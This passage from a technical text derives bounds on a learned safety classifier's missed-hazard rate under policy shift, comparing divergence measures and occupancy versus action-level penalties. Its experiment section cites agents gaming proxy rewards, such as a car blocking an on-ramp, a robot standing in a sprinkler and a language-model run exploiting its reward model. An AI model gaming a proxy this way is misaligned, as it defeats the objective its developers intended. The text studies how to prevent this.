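The proof is the same single step, because $\mathbf{1}_Z$ raised to any positive power is still $\mathbf{1}_Z$. Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2012), in *Multiple Source Adaptation and the Rényi Divergence*, write the result in terms of the Rényi divergence of order $\alpha$, which is $\frac{1}{\alpha-1}\log\mathbb{E}_\mu[w^\alpha]$. The bound is $\sqrt{Sm}$ at $\alpha=2$ and tends to $Cm$ as $\alpha\to\infty$. As $\alpha$ approaches 1, the bound rises to 1, which is trivial for a probability.

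A higher order gives more weight to extreme ratios, but it also raises the exponent on $m$, which helps tighten the bound when missed hazards are rare. For Policy One, the bound is 0.152 at order 1.5, 0.104 at order 2 and 0.100 at order 3. Esposito and colleagues leave open how best to make this trade-off in general. A developer with actual numbers can compute the bound at several orders and keep the smallest, since each is valid.

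These bounds also cannot be improved much if the developer knows only $m$ and the divergence. Mansour and colleagues construct a target distribution that stays within a given Rényi divergence and comes close to the bound. At Policy One's second moment, their construction reaches 95% of the bound.

Averages matter most when actions are continuous. Suppose the motor commands in the training data follow a normal distribution, and the new policy's commands follow one with the same mean and 1.5 times the variance. The density ratio grows without limit in the tails, so $C$ is infinite. *Policy Optimization via Importance Sampling* (2018) shows that when the new distribution is wider, the ratio has finite moments only of order below $\sigma_{\text{new}}^2/(\sigma_{\text{new}}^2-\sigma_{\text{old}}^2)$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance. That limit is 3 here, so the second moment is finite, and it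 equals 1.155. With $m=0.001$, the centred bound is 0.013. $M$ would be highest, at about 0.007, if the missed hazards all lay in the extreme tails. If the new variance were more than twice the old, the second moment would be infinite too.

### Total variation

The total variation distance is the total share of time that the new policy adds to the pairs it visits more often:

$$\mathrm{TV}=\sum_{s,a}\max\{0,\;d^\pi(s,a)-\mu(s,a)\}.$$

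At worst, the policy spends all the added time in missed hazards, so $M(\pi)\le m+\mathrm{TV}$. Policy One spends an extra 0.099 of its time in the wrap state and no extra time in any other state, so its $M(\pi)$ is exactly 0.100.

Total variation never exceeds 1, even when the policy visits pairs absent from the training data. The ratio, the chi-squared divergence and the Kullback–Leibler divergence introduced below are all infinite in that case. But a better classifier hardly tightens the bound, because lowering $m$ does not reduce total variation. In the survey by Redko and colleagues, most domain adaptation bounds are additive, like this one, and only a few multiply the source error by a measure of shift. The two kinds of bound differ greatly when hazards are rare.

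Siry, Webster and colleagues (2020), in *On the Theoretical Equivalence of Several Trade-Off Curves Assessing Statistical Proximity*, combine the two kinds. Choose any number $\lambda\ge 0$. On each pair, $d^\pi$ is at most $\lambda\mu$ plus whatever exceeds $\lambda\mu$. Adding this up over $Z$ gives

$$M(\pi)\;\le\;\lambda\,m+\sum_{s,a}\max\{0,\;d^\pi(s,a)-\lambda\,\mu(s,a)\}.$$

Setting $\lambda=1$ gives the total variation bound, and $\lambda=C$ gives $Cm$. For Policy One, every $\lambda$ between 1 and 100 gives a bound of 0.100, because each unit added to $\lambda$ raises $\lambda m$ by 0.001 and lowers the excess on the wrap by 0.001. With the service lift included, the maximum ratio gives 1, but $\lambda=100$ still gives 0.100 because the lift then counts only for the time the policy spends there.

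The best choice of $\lambda$ gives the sharpest bound possible from $m$ and the two distributions, if $Z$ may also contain part of a state. This bound amounts to ranking the pairs by density ratio and assuming that the missed hazards are the ones at the top, down to the point where their training share reaches $m$. The ranking requires both distributions in full, which a developer can compute for four states but not for camera images. Siry and colleagues acknowledge that estimating the bound from finite samples is a problem, as it is for total variation.

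They also note that a common version of the total variation bound uses the sum of absolute differences $|d^\pi-\mu|$, which is twice the TV defined above. In their example with two overlapping distributions, that version adds 1.24 to the source error and is useless, while the halved version adds 0.62.

### Kullback–Leibler divergence

Training methods often limit or penalise the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

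$$\mathrm{KL}=\sum_{s,a}d^\pi(s,a)\,\ln\frac{d^\pi(s,a)}{\mu(s,a)},$$

which is 0.387 for Policy One. To get from KL to a bound, sort all pairs into two groups, missed hazards and everything else. Merging pairs can't increase the divergence, because the function $t\ln t$ is convex. The two-group divergence therefore satisfies

$$\mathrm{kl}(M\,\|\,m)=M\ln\frac{M}{m}+(1-M)\ln\frac{1-M}{1-m}\;\le\;\mathrm{KL}.$$

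The left side grows as $M$ rises above $m$, and the bound is the value of $M$ at which the left side equals KL. A few rounds of bisection will find it. For Policy One it is 0.104. Once KL reaches $\ln(1/m)$, which is 6.9 in the warehouse, the bound is 1 and the policy could be spending all its time on missed hazards. Issa, Esposito and Gastpar (2019), in *Strengthened Information-theoretic Bounds on the Generalization Error*, prove that no smaller bound is possible from $m$ and KL alone. They also quote an older formula that avoids the bisection, $(\mathrm{KL}+\ln 2)/\ln(1/m)$, which gives 0.156 here.

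Pinsker's inequality is the more familiar route from KL to a difference in probabilities. As a function of $M$, $\mathrm{kl}(M\|m)$ has value and slope zero at $M=m$, and its second derivative is $1/(M(1-M))$, which is never below 4. So $\mathrm{kl}(M\|m)\ge 2(M-m)^2$, and

$$M(\pi)\;\le\;m+\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}.$$

For Policy One this gives 0.44, more than four times the true rate. As the proof shows, the bound is loose for rare events because Pinsker's inequality uses 4 as the second derivative for every $M$, which is exact only when $M$ is one half. The second derivative is about 1,000 at $M=0.001$ and 11 at $M=0.10$.

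The two-group argument extends beyond KL. Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020) show in *Robust Validation* that, for a broad class of divergences of the form $\mathbb{E}_\mu[f(w)]$ with $f$ convex, the worst case within a given distance always reduces to a problem with two outcomes. For chi-squared, the solution is the centred bound above, so that bound is also the best possible from its two inputs. They use the result to widen a model's prediction sets until they cover the correct answer often enough under every shift up to a chosen size.

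### What the bounds give for Policy One

The true missed-hazard rate is 0.10.

| Bound | Measure of shift | Its value | Bound on $M$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $Cm$ | Maximum ratio | 100 | 0.100 |
| $\sqrt{Sm}$ | Second moment | 10.84 | 0.104 |
| $m+\sqrt{\chi^2 m(1-m)}$ | Centred chi-squared | 9.84 | 0.100 |
| $m+\mathrm{TV}$ | Total variation | 0.099 | 0.100 |
| $m+\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$ | KL, by Pinsker | 0.387 | 0.44 |
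| Solve $\mathrm{kl}(M\Vert m)=\mathrm{KL}$ | KL, by inversion | 0.387 | 0.104 |

The two KL rows use the same information about the policy, so the difference between 0.44 and 0.104 comes entirely from the algebra. A developer who has a KL figure should always invert it. The two chi-squared rows differ much less because centring matters mainly for small shifts.

The other bounds agree so closely because Policy One is nearly the worst case for each of them. Almost all of its shift is towards the one state that the classifier misses. The agreement would not hold for Policy Two, which shifts just as far but towards a safe state.

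The bounds differ widely when the shift is broad but mild. Take a policy that visits half of the training distribution twice as often and never visits the other half, again with $m=0.001$. The maximum ratio is 2, which gives a bound of 0.002. Centred chi-squared gives 0.033, inverted KL 0.165, total variation 0.501 and Pinsker 0.59. Only the maximum ratio reflects the fact that no state has become more than twice as common, even though much of the policy's time has moved.

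The bound from the average, $\sqrt{Sm}$, is smaller than the bound from the maximum ratio, $Cm$, when $S<C^2m$. For Policy One, $S$ is 10.84 and $C^2m$ is 10, so the maximum gives a slightly smaller bound. With the service lift, $C^2m$ rises to 1,000 while $S$ hardly changes, so the average gives a much smaller bound. In the half-and-half case, $S$ is 2 and $C^2m$ is only 0.004, so the maximum gives the smaller bound. The average is therefore the better choice when a few rarely visited pairs have very high ratios, and the maximum is better when the ratio is moderate everywhere.

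### Why carry over missed hazards and not total error

Most results on domain adaptation concern a classifier's total error, which counts both false alarms and missed hazards. Their bounds remain valid for safety because the missed-hazard rate $M$ is part of the total error. But they can be far too pessimistic, because they also multiply the false alarms by the shift, while $V(\pi)\le\hat V(\pi)+M(\pi)$ needs no false-alarm term.

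For both cost models that Pandit and colleagues compared, the bound is much tighter when it uses missed hazards instead of total error. If a new policy had a density ratio of at most 5, the bound for their own model would be 0.04 using missed hazards (5 × 0.008) and 0.15 using total error (5 × 0.030). For the older model of Dai and colleagues, whose errors were all false alarms, total error gives 2.11, which is uninformative because a rate can't exceed 1. That model had no misses in 1,000 responses, so $m$ is below about 0.003 at 95% confidence, and the bound using missed hazards is at most about 0.015.

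The older model may be the better basis for a guarantee when judged by missed hazards, even though it is much worse on total error. Its false alarms raise the predicted violation rate, which makes the budget harder to meet.

Missed hazards are all pairs that the classifier labels safe, so $C$ need only be the largest ratio among those pairs. $\hat V(\pi)$ already counts the policy's visits to flagged states, even if those states are much rarer in the training data.

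### The largest shift that a budget allows

So far the policy was given and the bound followed. A training rule works in the other direction. Since $V(\pi)\le\hat V(\pi)+M(\pi)$, it is enough to require

$$\hat V(\pi)+C(\pi)\,m\;\le\;b,\qquad\text{or}\qquad C(\pi)\;\le\;\frac{b-\hat V(\pi)}{m}.$$

With $b=0.02$, a predicted rate of 0.01 and $m=0.001$, the density ratio may not exceed 10. Policy One, with a ratio of 100, fails. (So does Policy Two, although its true violation rate is within the budget.)

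Subtracting the largest possible missed-hazard rate from the budget in advance works only if the policy's shift is also limited. Without a limit, if the optimiser may return Policy One, subtracting 0.10 from 0.02 leaves a budget of −0.08. No policy is feasible, since a predicted rate can't be negative. A cap of 5 on the ratio leaves a predicted-cost budget of 0.015, and a cap of 10 leaves 0.01. At a cap of 20 the budget is zero, so the policy may not enter any flagged state, and above 20 no policy is feasible.

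The other bounds can be solved for the shift in the same way. The middle column below gives the largest shift each one allows if the missed-hazard rate may be at most 0.01. The right-hand column gives the smallest shift from $\mu$ that brings the predicted rate down to 0.01. The robot spends 5% of its time in visible spills in the training data, so the new policy has to differ from $\mu$ enough to avoid most of them. This minimum assumes that the time saved is spread evenly over the unflagged states.

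| Measure of shift | Largest value allowed | Smallest value needed to avoid the spills |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum ratio | 10 | 1.04 |
| Second moment | 0.1 | 1.03 |
| Centred chi-squared | 0.081 | 0.034 |
| Total variation | 0.009 | 0.04 |
| KL, by Pinsker | 0.00016 | 0.025 |
| KL, by inversion | 0.014 | 0.025 |

Only the maximum ratio and centred chi-squared leave any policy to choose from. The uncentred second moment is never below 1, so a limit of 0.1 rules out even an unchanged policy. Total variation and KL rule out every policy that avoids the spills, because both increase when a policy moves away from a detected hazard, just as they do when it moves towards an unknown one. Total variation and centred chi-squared therefore make very different training rules, even though their bounds were almost equally tight for Policy One.

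Part of the problem disappears if the developer measures the shift only among the pairs that the classifier passes. Let $\mu'$ and $d'$ be the training distribution and the policy's visits, each restricted to those pairs and rescaled to sum to 1. Then $M(\pi)=(1-\hat V(\pi))\,d'(Z)$, and the developer can use any of the inequalities to bound $d'(Z)$ from $\mu'(Z)=m/0.95$. A policy that avoids spills and spreads the saved time evenly shows no shift by this measure, so even the total variation rule accepts it.

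The developer can also keep the shift and improve the classifier, for example by lowering the threshold at which it flags a state. How much this lowers the bound on $M$ depends heavily on which measure of shift is used. Suppose a policy is exactly at the allowed limit for each measure, so that the bound is 0.01, and $m$ then falls a thousandfold. The maximum-ratio bound also falls a thousandfold, to 0.00001. The centred chi-squared bound falls to 0.0003, inverted KL to 0.002, and total variation only to 0.009. A lower threshold also tends to produce more false alarms, which raise $\hat V(\pi)$ and use up some of the budget.

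### Penalties in current training methods

Methods for language models usually add a penalty for moving away from a reference model. In the Safe RLHF rule, as stated in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, training maximises reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the reference model, under the usual limit on average learned cost. If the cost model's training responses came from the reference model, and the prompts stay the same, this is the KL divergence between $d^\pi$ and $\mu$. The rule therefore acts on both $\hat V(\pi)$ and the shift. The penalty doesn't cap the shift, because a large enough reward can outweigh it, so the developer still has to measure the KL divergence of the finished policy and invert it.

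KL also only weakly penalises the shifts that matter most for rare hazards. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) proposes the chi-squared divergence instead and argues that it measures how well a learned reward model's accuracy transfers to a new policy. As averages over the policy's own outputs, the KL penalty is $\beta\ln w$ and the chi-squared penalty is $\beta w$. At $w = 100$, the KL term is $4.6\beta$ and the chi-squared term is $100\beta$. The paper proves that the amount of data its method needs depends on how well the reference model covers the policy one hopes to match, whereas for methods that don't allow for gaps in the data it depends on the worst-covered policy in the class. These results concern reward, but the centred bound gives the same reason to penalise chi-squared when the learned quantity is a cost.

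The choice between KL and chi-squared matters less for small changes to the policy. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) also finds a better worst-case guarantee for chi-squared, but notes that the two divergences stay close when the class of policies excludes large departures from the reference. That paper also puts KL below half of $\chi^2$ as defined here, which is not true in general, since KL is 0.69 and half of $\chi^2$ is 0.5 in the half-and-half example. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* puts KL below $\chi^2$ itself, and that inequality is safe to use.

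*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) describes a different improvement, which requires the model to satisfy the limit on learned cost with high probability. This guards against an unlucky sample of responses. The paper's plots also use the trained cost model to label responses as harmful, so the guarantee applies to $\hat V(\pi)$. To extend it to $V(\pi)$, a developer would have to add one of the bounds on $M(\pi)$ above.

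Limiting how much a robot policy's action probabilities change in each state does not by itself limit $w$, because small changes in which actions it chooses can lead to different states, and the differences build up over a run.

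## How far a change of policy moves the visited states

A developer controls a policy through the action probabilities $\pi(a\mid s)$ that its network outputs. Most training penalties compare these probabilities, state by state, with those of an earlier policy. But the bounds on missed hazards depend on the occupancy measure, which also reflects where the actions lead. To relate the action probabilities to the occupancy measure, suppose that a single policy $\pi_0$ collected the training data, so that $\mu=d^{\pi_0}$.

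In any one state, the total variation distance between the two policies' action probabilities is the smallest share of decisions on which they must differ. Let $\kappa$ be the average of this distance over the states that $\pi_0$ visits:

$$\kappa=\sum_s \mu(s)\,\mathrm{TV}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s),\,\pi_0(\cdot\mid s)\big).$$

A developer can compute $\kappa$ from old logs without running the new policy.

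### From actions to visits

Achiam and colleagues prove that the distance between the two distributions of visited states is at most

$$\mathrm{TV}\big(d^\pi,\mu\big)\;\le\;\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\kappa.$$

The proof starts from a balance equation that every occupancy measure satisfies. Let $p_0$ be the distribution of starting states, and let $P_\pi$ and $P_0$ be the matrices that move a distribution of states one step forward under each policy. Then $d^\pi=(1-\gamma)p_0+\gamma P_\pi d^\pi$ and $\mu=(1-\gamma)p_0+\gamma P_0\,\mu$. Subtracting the second from the first gives

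$$d^\pi-\mu=\gamma P_\pi(d^\pi-\mu)+\gamma(P_\pi-P_0)\mu.$$

The first term on the right is the existing difference after one more step. Applying the same transition rule to two distributions can't increase the distance between them, so this term is at most $\gamma$ times the distance. The second term is the difference added when the policies act differently in the same states, and it is at most $\gamma\kappa$. The distance is therefore at most $\gamma$ times itself plus $\gamma\kappa$, and solving for it gives the lemma. Swapping the two policies gives the same bound with $\kappa$ averaged over the new policy's visits.

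When the cost depends on the action as well as the state, the bound must cover state-action pairs. A lemma in *On Value Discrepancy of Imitation Learning* (2019) covers them. Adding $\kappa$ for the choice of action raises the bound to $\kappa/(1-\gamma)$.

With $\gamma=0.99$, the horizon factor $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ is 99, so a policy that changes 1% of its actions may move the visited states by a distance of up to 0.99, where the maximum is 1. Substituting this into $M(\pi)\le m+\mathrm{TV}$ gives a bound of 0.991 on the warehouse's missed-hazard rate, which is useless. To lower this bound to 0.01, $\kappa$ would have to be below 0.00009, or about one changed action in 11,000.

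### A one-way door

A factor of 99 could be an artefact of the proof, so it is worth looking for an environment where it occurs. Take a room with a one-way door. The old policy never uses the door, while the new one goes through with probability 0.01 at each step and otherwise acts the same. If $x$ is the share of discounted time that the new policy spends beyond the door, then

$$x=\gamma\,\big[0.01\,(1-x)+x\big],\qquad\text{so}\qquad x=\frac{0.0099}{0.0199}=0.4975.$$

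Changing one action in a hundred makes the robot spend half its time in a place that the training data do not cover. The lemma gives 0.99, twice the true value, because it also counts changes made after the robot is already there, which have no further effect. This overcounting shrinks as the policy change gets smaller. When one action in a thousand changes, the lemma gives 0.099 and the true value is 0.090.

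Another environment reaches 0.99 exactly. Suppose every run starts at a fork, both branches are dead ends, and the old policy always turns left while the new one always turns right. The fork takes up only the first step of each run, which has weight $1-\gamma=0.01$, so $\kappa$ is 0.01 even though the policies disagree completely there. After that step, they visit no state in common. A small average $\kappa$ therefore does not rule out a decisive change in a state that takes up little time. If the action change is at most $\kappa$ in every state, the smaller limit $\gamma\kappa/(1-\gamma+\gamma\kappa)$ holds, and the door reaches it.

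Xu, Li and Yu (2020), in *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments*, came to the same conclusion about programs that learn by copying an expert. Behavioural cloning trains a policy to match the expert's action probabilities. If the average KL divergence between them is $\varepsilon$, and no reward exceeds $R_{\max}$ in size, the learner's total reward falls short of the expert's by at most

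$$\frac{2\sqrt{2}\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\varepsilon}.$$

One factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ comes from adding up rewards over the run and would disappear in a rate. The other comes from drift in the visited states. Xu and colleagues show that the square is unavoidable in the worst case, using an example with a starting state and two states that the agent can never leave. Generative adversarial imitation learning trains the policy to match the expert's occupancy measure instead, and its bound has only a single factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$. (They add that this does not make it the better method overall.)

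The factor is much smaller where the robot can recover from an unusual action. If the door works both ways and the robot comes back with probability 0.1 per step, the share of time beyond it falls from 0.4975 to 0.083. If it always comes back on the next step, the share is 0.0098. The lemma gives 0.99 in all three cases because it makes no assumption about recovery. Suppose instead that every step under the new policy shrinks the distance between any two distributions of states by at least a share $\beta$. The same derivation then gives

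$$\mathrm{TV}\big(d^\pi,\mu\big)\;\le\;\frac{\gamma\kappa}{1-\gamma+\gamma\beta}.$$

For the door with a return probability of 0.1, $\beta$ is 0.11 and the bound is 0.083, which is also the exact value. Establishing such a $\beta$ for a real warehouse would be hard, because a single trap makes $\beta$ zero.

A policy may need to change only slightly to shift the states it visits. In the warehouse example, Policy One spends an extra 0.099 of its time on wrap. If the wrap lay in a dead end that the robot could not leave, entering it with probability 0.0011 per step, or about once in 900 steps, would produce the same increase.

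### Guarantees built on the lemma

Achiam and colleagues proved the lemma in order to limit how far one training update can overshoot a cost budget. Their method, Constrained Policy Optimization, estimates the new policy's cost on the states that the previous policy visited, and it caps the average KL divergence between the two policies' actions at some value $k$. The expected discounted cost after the update is then at most

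$$B+\frac{\gamma\sqrt{2k}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,A,$$

where $B$ is the budget and $A$ measures the largest change in expected future cost that the new choice of action makes in any state. Their experiments on simulated robots used $\gamma=0.995$ and $k=0.01$, for which the multiplier of $A$ is about 5,600. In one task the budget was 5, so $A$ would have to be below 0.0009 to keep the permitted overshoot smaller than the budget itself. The trained policies did enforce their constraints successfully, but the theorem can hardly be the reason. Achiam and colleagues also describe a version of the update that would satisfy the constraints exactly. They did not use it because its penalty is so steep for $\gamma$ near 1 that training would move in very small steps.

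A learned cost leaves two more gaps in the guarantee. First, the guarantee limits only the overshoot in predicted cost, since nobody can compute $A$ for hazards that the classifier misses. Second, the cap applies to the distance from the previous policy, not from $\pi_0$, so small steps can add up over hundreds of updates to a large departure from the training data.

Koirala, Jiang and colleagues (2024) apply the same lemma to policies learned from a fixed dataset in *Latent Safety-Constrained Policy Approach for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*. They assume that the learned policy is close in KL divergence to a safe policy, and that the safe policy is close to the optimal one. Even if both divergences are only 0.0002, with $\gamma$ at 0.99 and no single cost above 1, their bound allows the discounted cost to exceed the budget by 400, although the largest possible discounted cost is 100.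 They call the factor $1/(1-\gamma)^2$ inevitable, which is right for a worst case. In their experiments, the method's average cost stayed within the limit on all 28 benchmark tasks, but the bound did not contribute to that result.

### Ratios over a whole run

A limit on the ratio of action probabilities covers rare actions better than a limit on their average difference does, but it still allows the probability of a long run to change greatly, because that probability is a product over the run's steps. If the new policy may make any action up to 1.1 times as likely, a run of 100 steps can become $1.1^{100}$, or about 13,800, times as likely.

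The effect can be large in absolute terms too. Suppose a robot must go straight for 100 steps to reach the far end of an aisle, and never comes back once it turns off. If it goes straight with probability 0.90 at each step under the old policy, it reaches the end in about one run in 37,600. If that probability is 0.99 under the new policy, it reaches the end in 37% of runs. When $\hat V(\pi)$ was 0.01, the safety budget capped the ratio at 10. To keep the ratio over 100 steps below that cap, the per-step ratio would have to stay below about 1.023.

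The density ratio $w$ of a pair is the average of these run ratios over the old policy's runs that end there. When many routes lead to the same place, high and low ratios partly cancel and $w$ stays moderate. The aisle has only one route, so its ratio isn't averaged with any others.

KL divergence behaves better because it uses logarithms, which add up over the steps instead of multiplying. For a run that stops after each step with probability $1-\gamma$, the KL divergence between the two policies' whole runs is the average action-level divergence divided by $1-\gamma$. Keeping only the last pair of each run can't increase it, so

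$$\mathrm{KL}(d^\pi\,\|\,\mu)\;\le\;\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_s d^\pi(s)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot\mid s)\big).$$

For rare hazards, this bound is far more useful than the total variation lemma. With an average action-level KL of 0.001 and $\gamma=0.99$, the divergence between occupancy measures is at most 0.1, and inverting it with $m=0.001$ gives a missed-hazard rate of at most 0.037. Pinsker's inequality and the lemma give a bound of 2.2, which is uninformative because a rate cannot exceed 1.

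The horizon factor still applies, however. Policy One's occupancy measure has a KL divergence of 0.387 from $\mu$, so its average action-level KL must be at least 0.0039. A cap of 0.01, the step size Achiam and colleagues used in their robot experiments, would not by itself exclude this policy.

### A bound from the correlation between proxy and truth

The alternative is to penalise the change in occupancy directly. Laidlaw and colleagues prove what such a penalty guarantees for rewards. Let $R$ be the true reward and $\tilde R$ the proxy that training uses, and let $J(\pi,R)$ be the average of $R$ over $d^\pi$. On the visits of a base policy, here $\pi_0$, the two rewards have standard deviations $\sigma_R$ and $\sigma_{\tilde R}$ and a positive correlation $\rho$. For every policy $\pi$ that visits no pair outside the base policy's visits,

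$$\frac{J(\pi,R)-J(\pi_0,R)}{\sigma_R}\;\ge\;\frac{1}{\rho}\left(\frac{J(\pi,\tilde R)-J(\pi_0,\tilde R)}{\sigma_{\tilde R}}-\sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2(d^\pi\,\|\,\mu)}\right).$$

The true improvement is at least the proxy improvement minus a penalty for the shift, all divided by the correlation $\rho$. In the proof, $Z$ and $\tilde Z$ are the true and proxy rewards, each rescaled to mean 0 and variance 1 under $\mu$. The difference $\tilde Z-\rho Z$ then has mean 0 and variance $1-\rho^2$ under $\mu$, so the Cauchy–Schwarz step behind the centred chi-squared bound limits its average under $d^\pi$. This limit is the penalty, which is zero when the correlation is perfect.

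A cost is a negative reward, so setting $R=-c$ and $\tilde R=-\hat c$ turns the theorem into an upper bound on the true violation rate:

$$V(\pi)\;\le\;V(\pi_0)+\frac{\sigma_c}{\rho}\left(\frac{\hat V(\pi)-\hat V(\pi_0)}{\sigma_{\hat c}}+\sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

In the warehouse, $V(\pi_0)$ is 0.051 and $\hat V(\pi_0)$ is 0.05, and the standard deviations of $c$ and $\hat c$ are 0.220 and 0.218. Their correlation is 0.990, even though the classifier is 99.9% accurate, because hazards are rare, so $c$ has a small variance and each miss lowers the correlation more. Policy One has $\chi^2=9.84$, which gives a bound of 0.1104, and its true violation rate is 0.11. Policy Two has the same bound, but its true rate is only 0.011.

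Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, sharpen the result. They compute the worst case over every reward that has the given correlation with the proxy and a given mean and variance. Wherever the base policy never goes, that worst case is arbitrarily bad. Elsewhere it gives, in terms of costs,

$$V(\pi)\;\le\;V(\pi_0)+\sigma_c\left(\rho z+\sqrt{(1-\rho^2)(\chi^2-z^2)}\right),\qquad z=\frac{\hat V(\pi)-\hat V(\pi_0)}{\sigma_{\hat c}}.$$

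For Policy One the bound falls only slightly, to 0.1100. Subtracting $z^2$ matters more for cautious policies. At a predicted rate of 0.01, $z^2$ is 0.034, which is also the smallest chi-squared divergence at which a policy can reach this rate. The refined bound therefore does not penalise the shift needed to avoid the spills that the classifier detects. At the same predicted rate and a budget of 0.02, it allows divergences up to 0.114, compared with 0.094 for the version from Laidlaw and colleagues and 0.081 for the centred bound on missed hazards.

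Liu and colleagues also turn their worst case into a training method, which achieved higher worst-case reward than Laidlaw and colleagues' method in all their environments. Some advantage is to be expected, since the new method optimises worst-case reward.

The correlation can be a poor summary of a cost classifier because it counts false alarms as heavily as misses. Pandit and colleagues tested two cost models against human labels. Their own had a correlation of 0.94 with the labels, while the older one, which had no misses but many false alarms, had only 0.23. The bounds on missed hazards avoid this problem, but the correlation bound also works for costs that are not 0 or 1, such as a graded measure of harm.

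The guarantee may also fail to certify any improvement. Laidlaw and colleagues construct environments in which some policy beats the base policy on both the proxy and the true reward, yet no policy has a guaranteed improvement above zero. Training on the guarantee would then not make the policy worse, but it would not improve it either.

### Why an action-level penalty has no such guarantee

Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that penalising changes in action probabilities cannot replace the occupancy penalty in general. Their theorem covers any increasing function of any f-divergence, including KL and chi-squared. For each such penalty and each correlation below 1 between proxy and true reward, there is an environment where a policy raises the penalised proxy reward but earns less true reward than the base policy.

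The construction has four states. Two are absorbing, and in those the proxy and true rewards agree. The other two are a good state with true reward 1 and a bad state with true reward −1, but the proxy swaps these two rewards. The agent can move from the good state to the bad one but can never return. The base policy makes this move with probability $1-\gamma$ per step, and the new policy makes it with probability $2(1-\gamma)$.

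With $\gamma=0.99$ and a correlation of 0.9, the probability of leaving rises from 0.01 to 0.02. The share of time in the bad state rises by a third, from 0.025 to 0.033, so the true reward falls by 0.0166 and the proxy reward rises by the same amount. The average action-level KL divergence is only 0.000065. A developer could raise the penalty coefficient until the penalty outweighed the proxy gain, but the new coefficient would be too small for a $\gamma$ closer to 1, because as $\gamma$ approaches 1 the change in actions shrinks to zero while the time in the bad state still rises by a third. The occupancy penalty from the theorem is 0.032, about twice the proxy gain, which is enough to rule out the policy.

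The counterexample does not contradict the lemma of Achiam and colleagues, because its penalty is fixed before the environment, including the discount factor, is chosen. A developer who knows $\gamma$ can multiply the action-level penalty by the horizon factor and obtain a valid bound, but must then take the tiny steps described above.

### Experiments in five environments

Laidlaw and colleagues compared the penalties in five environments where optimising the proxy alone is known to go wrong.

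- In traffic control, the proxy is again average speed. Without a penalty, the controlled car stops on the on-ramp so that highway traffic never has to let anyone in.
- In pandemic mitigation, the agent sets the level of lockdown, and the proxy leaves out the political cost.
- In glucose monitoring, the agent gives insulin to a simulated patient with diabetes. The true reward measures health risk, while the proxy puts the price of insulin first.
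- In the language-model task, a small reward model serves as the proxy and a larger one as the truth.
- In a small grid world, a robot waters tomatoes. The proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler, from where all the tomatoes look watered.

The experiments used five random seeds for each combination of environment, penalty and penalty coefficient, and $\gamma=0.99$ in every environment except the language-model task. The table gives the median true reward for each penalty at its best coefficient, where higher is better.

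| | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | Language model | Grid world |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Action KL | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Action chi-squared | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| State-action occupancy KL | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | – | 6.86 |
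| State-action occupancy chi-squared | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | – | 9.17 |

The difference between an action penalty and an occupancy penalty is clearest in glucose monitoring. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step stays close to the base policy in its actions, but the patient's glucose drifts far out of the healthy range. An action penalty prevented the worst of this but did not beat the base policy at any of the 21 settings tried. A policy trained with the chi-squared occupancy penalty scored −47.6, close to the −43.4 of a policy trained on the true reward.

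Action penalties did help in traffic control, where they removed over 40% of the base policy's loss, nearly as much as the state-action occupancy penalties did. A chi-squared penalty on states alone did worse there than either action penalty, at −2.18. The action penalties helped slightly in the grid world and hardly at all in the pandemic task.

Selecting the best coefficient requires the true reward, which limits what a developer can conclude from these figures. In glucose monitoring, the state-action chi-squared penalty gave −47.5 at a coefficient of 0.01 but −113.3 at 0.05, well below the base policy. The training method also departs from the theorem. It estimates density ratios with a neural network, clips the resulting penalty, and drops the most extreme 1% of ratios at either end when estimating the chi-squared divergence. These steps keep training stable, but the largest ratios are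 where a rare missed hazard would do the most damage. The results are good evidence that penalising occupancy works better than penalising actions in long tasks, but they do not guarantee a violation rate for any of the trained policies.

### Language models and single responses

The table has no occupancy results for the language model because the two kinds of penalty coincide there. The policy chooses the whole response $a$ but has no influence on the prompt $s$, so the prompt's probability cancels in the density ratio:

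$$w(s,a)=\frac{p_0(s)\,\pi(a\mid s)}{p_0(s)\,\pi_0(a\mid s)}=\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_0(a\mid s)}.$$

There is no horizon factor, and a developer can compute the density ratio from the two models' output probabilities. Laidlaw and colleagues show that if each token (a word or piece of a word) counts as a separate action, the two KL penalties still agree once the factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ is included, because only one sequence of tokens leads to any given text.

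The choice of divergence still matters. Laidlaw and colleagues used another language model to compare the trained models' responses with the base model's. With the chi-squared penalty, all five training runs had win rates between 52% and 54%. With the KL penalty, the median win rate was 51.5%, but one run had exploited the proxy and had a win rate of only 12%.

The horizon matters again in longer conversations, because earlier responses influence what the user or a software tool returns next. Laidlaw and colleagues expect action and occupancy penalties to differ for such agents. Suppose each response has a chi-squared divergence of 0.1 from the base model, whatever came before, and missed hazards make up 0.001 of the base model's responses at every turn. The centred bound on the missed-hazard rate is 0.011 for the first response. Second moments multiply from turn to turn, so by the twentieth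 response the divergence of the whole conversation is $1.1^{20}-1=5.7$ and the bound is 0.077. The divergence measured by an action-level penalty would still be 0.1 per turn.

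## Estimating the density ratio from logged data

The bounds so far treated the density ratio $w=d^\pi/\mu$ as known. A developer can tabulate it for four states, but has to estimate it when the states are camera images. An estimate $\hat w$ supplies the maximum ratio or second moment that the bounds require. It also gives a direct estimate of the missed-hazard rate from $n$ held-out labelled pairs:

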